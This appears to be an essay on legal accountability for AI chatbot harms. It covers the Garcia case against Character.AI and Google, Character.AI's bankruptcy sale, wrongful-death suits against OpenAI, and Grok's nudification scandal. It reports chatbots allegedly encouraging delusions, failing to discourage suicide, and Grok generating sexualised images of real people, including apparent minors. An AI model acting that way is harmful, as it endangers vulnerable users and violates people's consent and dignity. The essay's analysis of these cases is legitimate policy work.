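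Conway's treatment of Google shows how old warnings can later be used as evidence against a company. Garcia alleged that Google employees had researched the dangers of LaMDA, the model she says Character.AI was built on. Conway wrote that this, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew a defective product was reaching the public. Goldman objects that the court could not yet consider what either company had done since 2021 to address those concerns. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so Google might well have won the point later.

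A company's lawyers could conclude from this that it is safer not to research dangers. Whether they are right depends on the legal claim. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge, so Google would have been better off against that claim if its employees had never looked. Ignorance is little help against claims of negligence, which depends on what a company should have known, or strict product liability, which doesn't require the manufacturer to know about the defect. A company that deliberately avoids learning about a danger also risks being found wilfully blind. Companies can be held liable despite their ignorance often enough to make research worthwhile for most of them, but the law would encourage it more if honest testing clearly counted in a defendant's favour.

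### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Its finances don't support crediting the lawsuits with bringing down a dangerous product. Computing cost the company $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures from 404 Media in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

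The product may also outlast the company. On 2 December Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). About $24.7 million of the bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

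Forty-two attorneys general had objected to the terms of the sale in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they complained that the contract didn't name the buyer's investors or put any duties on the buyer, a company formed only on 13 November. Character.AI replied that the buyer was committed to its safety and privacy standards and would not receive the accounts of under-18s.

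That exclusion depends on users having given their real age. According to the company's records, it had 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. If 5% of the other 19.5 million belonged to children who had lied about their age, the buyer would get about 975,000 children's accounts. Chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the sale is due to close, and will bind the new owner whatever the contract says.

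Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can be made to pay for harm. The two sales would bring in a little over $50 million for everyone Character.AI owes, so a court could not make the company pay more than that. The founders had returned to Google before the first suit, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Shazeer moved to OpenAI in June 2026. Garcia named both men as defendants, and they were part of the settlement. But a founder deciding today how carefully to launch could look at Shazeer's career and conclude that the personal risk is small.

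### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They alleged that the company had rushed GPT-4o through safety testing to beat Google, and that its systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm but no one had stepped in. OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

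Several changes followed the suit quickly:

- On the day of the suit, OpenAI said that parental controls were coming and admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.
- On 16 September, hours before Adam's father and Garcia testified in the Senate, it announced a system to estimate users' ages.
- On 29 September it launched the parental controls, which can alert a parent when a teenager seems to be in acute distress.
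- In October it reported that, after consulting more than 170 clinicians, it had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about mental health by 65% to 80%, on its own measure.
- In January 2026 it began using the age estimates to give likely minors a more restricted ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not attribute any of these changes to the lawsuit. It said that much of the work was already under way, and that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to explain its plans sooner than it had intended. The claim about earlier work is credible, because the less flattering GPT-5 came out 19 days before the Raines sued, and few companies could design, build and test parental controls in five weeks. By citing the cases, OpenAI came close to conceding that the deaths, and the attention they received, affected the timing. For a family whose child was in trouble that autumn, the timing mattered a good deal,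 even though the suit probably only brought forward changes that OpenAI would have made eventually.

Plaintiffs filed seven more suits on a single day in November 2025, and by June 2026 OpenAI was fighting more than a dozen over consumer safety and wrongful death, according to Harrison Dupré. Florida sued that month. On 14 October, eight more state attorneys general sued, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

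A state may be harder to satisfy than a family, because it can refuse to settle until the product changes when a grieving parent can't. The October suits were less than two months old in early December, so it is too soon to link them to any product change.

### Grok and the ban on nudification

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could post a photograph of a real woman and have Grok undress her. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it published the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of them apparently of children. (The group counted swimwear as sexualised, and X had once sued it, so it isn't a neutral observer.)

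On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this merely turned unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. Later that day X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

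xAI went from a paywall to a real restriction in five days, whereas Character.AI took a year to end open-ended chat for minors. Public anger was also intense and may have been enough on its own. But when a country blocks a product, the company loses its users there immediately, while damages from a lawsuit come years later, if at all. Indonesia and Malaysia both restored access within about a month, after xAI promised safeguards. In early February, however, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sometimes produce sexualised pictures of people, even when told that those people had not consented.

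Whether xAI meant any of this is disputed. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok makes pictures only when users ask for them, and that it refuses anything illegal. On this account, users misused an ordinary tool. His critics replied that xAI had given its image generator a "spicy" mode for sexual content months earlier and had put the editing feature where anyone could use it on a stranger's photograph. In Hoffmann's terms, they saw the case as closer to harm by design. Nothing made public in January proved that anyone at xAI wanted women to be humiliated. But once the images were all over X, the company knew what its system was doing, and its first response was to charge for the feature. Recklessness, or even knowledge, is therefore easier to argue in xAI's case than in the case of most developers who plead good intentions.

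A ban can make the argument over intent less important, because a regulator can test what a system produces far more easily than it can establish what its makers meant to do. The European Union's ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The amendment that added the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers seem to find it easier to agree on banning one product that almost nobody defends than on testing thousands of useful ones.

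### Where the law works badly

Courts move more slowly than AI companies. Garcia's case lasted more than a year and never reached a jury. OpenAI retired GPT-4o less than six months after the Raines sued over it, so any verdict will concern a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose.

Settlements also leave the law unclear. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to treat its output as speech at that stage. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory, and Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech. The parties settled before a higher court could rule on the question, so the next judge can decide it afresh, and developers still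 don't know which design choices could lose them a case.

The case influenced politicians. Seven states introduced chatbot bills in 2025, and the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* credits cases like Garcia's for them. The group is allied with the plaintiffs, so it has an interest in making that claim, but the timing is consistent with it.

Enforcement is hardest against people whom authorities can't identify. Attorneys general from most states could not learn who was behind the company buying Character.AI, even with a bankruptcy court overseeing the sale. A volunteer who posts nudification code under a false name, from a country that doesn't cooperate with EU regulators, faces much less risk of being penalized by them. A ban can still get such code removed from app stores and cut off from payment companies.

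Caution also has drawbacks. Many of Character.AI's teenage users were upset to lose their characters, and most had presumably come to no harm. Age estimates also restrict some adults. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users are minors, and that the system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. Out of every 1,000 users, it restricts 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of those restricted are adults. They can usually prove their age, but only by providing an identity document or a photograph of their face.

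Goldman's larger worry is that Conway's reasoning could make anyone who supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other companies build with it. Suppliers might then stop letting outsiders build on their models, which would concentrate the industry in fewer companies. But suppliers are sometimes the only ones with enough money to compensate a victim, as Character.AI's finances suggest. Much depends on whether courts distinguish between a supplier that helped adapt its model for a risky product and one that only sold access to it. Conway did give weight to how closely Google had worked with Character.AI.

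Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would act before anybody has been hurt. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate the most advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing one of these advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
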